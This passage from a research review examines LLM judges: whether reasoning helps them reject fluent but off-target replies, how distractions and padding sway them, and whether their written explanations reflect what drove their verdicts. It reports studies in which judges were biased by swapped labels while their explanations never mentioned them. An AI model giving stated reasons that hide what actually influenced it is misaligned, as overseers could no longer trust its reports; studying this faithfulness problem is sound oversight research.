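Chat Hard is the category most relevant to adversarial negatives. In many of its pairs, the worse answer is fluent but responds to a slightly different request, much as the movie reply seems to respond to a different question. Reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy in this category by 18.7 points, more than any other kind of help did. The next best, a reference answer from a stronger model, brought its accuracy without reasoning to 70.3%. But the smallest model stayed below 50% with or without reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for a lack of ability.

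Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to distractions. When Jayarao and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences, such as one about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, reasoning raised the consistency of the model's verdicts from 89.2% to 93.8%. When they made the worse answer longer, reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. These results suggest that a reasoning judge won't be swayed by just any irrelevant detail, although none of the distractions reused words from the request.

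*Reasoning Is Not Free* reports more mixed results for Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on three collections of such comparisons. Long reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and programming and only slightly on knowledge and safety questions, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. Both prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compares long reasoning with short explanations rather than with no reasoning.

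Three of its cases show how the effect varies:

- Two answers counted how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the more detailed answer, which was wrong. With reasoning, it did the sum itself, 7 + 1 = 8, and chose correctly.
- One answer attributed the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly both ways.
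- In a medical question, the judge chose correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, it decided that the question was mainly about testing the sense of vibration, and chose the wrong answer.

The movie reply probably resembles the Mars case, because comparing it with the question makes its fault obvious. The reply to Kevin about old school friends is more like the medical case. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the judge interprets the question, and longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to misinterpret it.

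The models were also poor at deciding when to reason. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether a comparison needed careful thought, all three answered yes more than 99% of the time. Reasoning about nearly every comparison made the two larger models use about six times as many tokens.

Larionov and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models as judges of summaries and translations, which seldom have a single right answer, using human ratings as the standard. Their test includes the pair from *DRE*. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, the average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.315 for the distilled R1 and 0.375 for Llama 3.3 70B. On a second collection, the figures were 0.556 and 0.624. The non-reasoning model also did better on both collections in the other three pairs of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models.

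One exception was the full DeepSeek-R1 on consistency, which is whether the article supports what the summary states. Its correlation was 0.565, while its non-reasoning counterpart's was 0.331. This result is encouraging because checking a summary against an article is a little like checking a reply against a question. But the distilled 70B version was worse than Llama on consistency too, at 0.228 against 0.293.

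Which of two models judges better can depend on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* reports that the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 picked the better answer 79.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On SummEval, however, the distilled R1 had an average correlation of 0.174 and Llama 0.228. Reasoning seems to help most when a judge can verify an answer, and less when it has to match people's sense of quality. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of text with images, also found larger gains on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, and little gain for models larger than 8B.

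A judge can often verify that a reply fails to answer a question, but it has no such test for how engaging people will find the reply. This may be why reasoning made so little difference in *DRE*, where the human score averages four qualities. Reasoning would be more likely to help with a yes/no question about whether the reply fits.

Larionov and colleagues also found that the models wrote longer reasoning for texts they scored low. The correlation alone doesn't show why. Bad texts may take longer to describe, or longer reasoning may lead a judge to find more faults, which could make it stricter and add to the false rejections.

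### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A judge's written reasons may not show why it accepted an adversarial negative, which would limit their use in studying such replies. For example, a judge that accepts the reply about the pet might write that it is a joke, or that it continues the subject of care. In either case, the repeated words "look after" could still have swayed the judge.

Experiments with false labels show that a judge's explanation can omit what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as new or old, or as the work of a person, an expert or an LLM, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, swapping "new" and "old" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that open-weight models sometimes acknowledged such cues, while GPT-4o, Claude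 and Gemini did so less often but were no less biased.

A model's stated reasons may have influenced its answer even if they omit a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and a mention does not prove influence either, because a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Counting acknowledgments is also error-prone. By human judgment, only 36% of the acknowledgments flagged by a small LLM in the paper's tests were real, compared with 80% of those flagged by GPT-4o.

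Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at how explanations change when the verdict does not. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two paraphrases of the same summary, with labels saying which came from an LLM. The labels changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues measure the change as

δ = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

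Here x and y are numerical representations of the two explanations, and cos is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. They report an average δ of about 0.75 to 0.81, which implies a cosine of −0.5 or lower. That is implausible for two explanations of the same comparison. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define.

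Their second experiment compared ways of asking for reasons. They padded one summary with repetitive text and measured how far the verdicts moved toward it:

- With a direct verdict and a short explanation, the probability of preferring the padded summary rose by 0.04 to 0.11.
- With instructions to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it rose by 0.09 to 0.14.
- When the judge first had to write notes with supporting quotations, and then score from those notes alone, it rose by at most 0.02.

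Asking for more structured reasoning therefore made the judges easier to mislead, while tying the reasoning to quotations had the opposite effect. The second result is not entirely clear, because the printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may not have reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues also reported no confidence intervals and tested only summaries.

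The quotation method would need a change to work on adversarial negatives. A judge could quote "Is it worth seeing?" and "it was worth watching it" as proof that the movie reply answers the question, since the quotations match so well. To prevent this, the judge would also have to write down what "it" refers to in each quotation.
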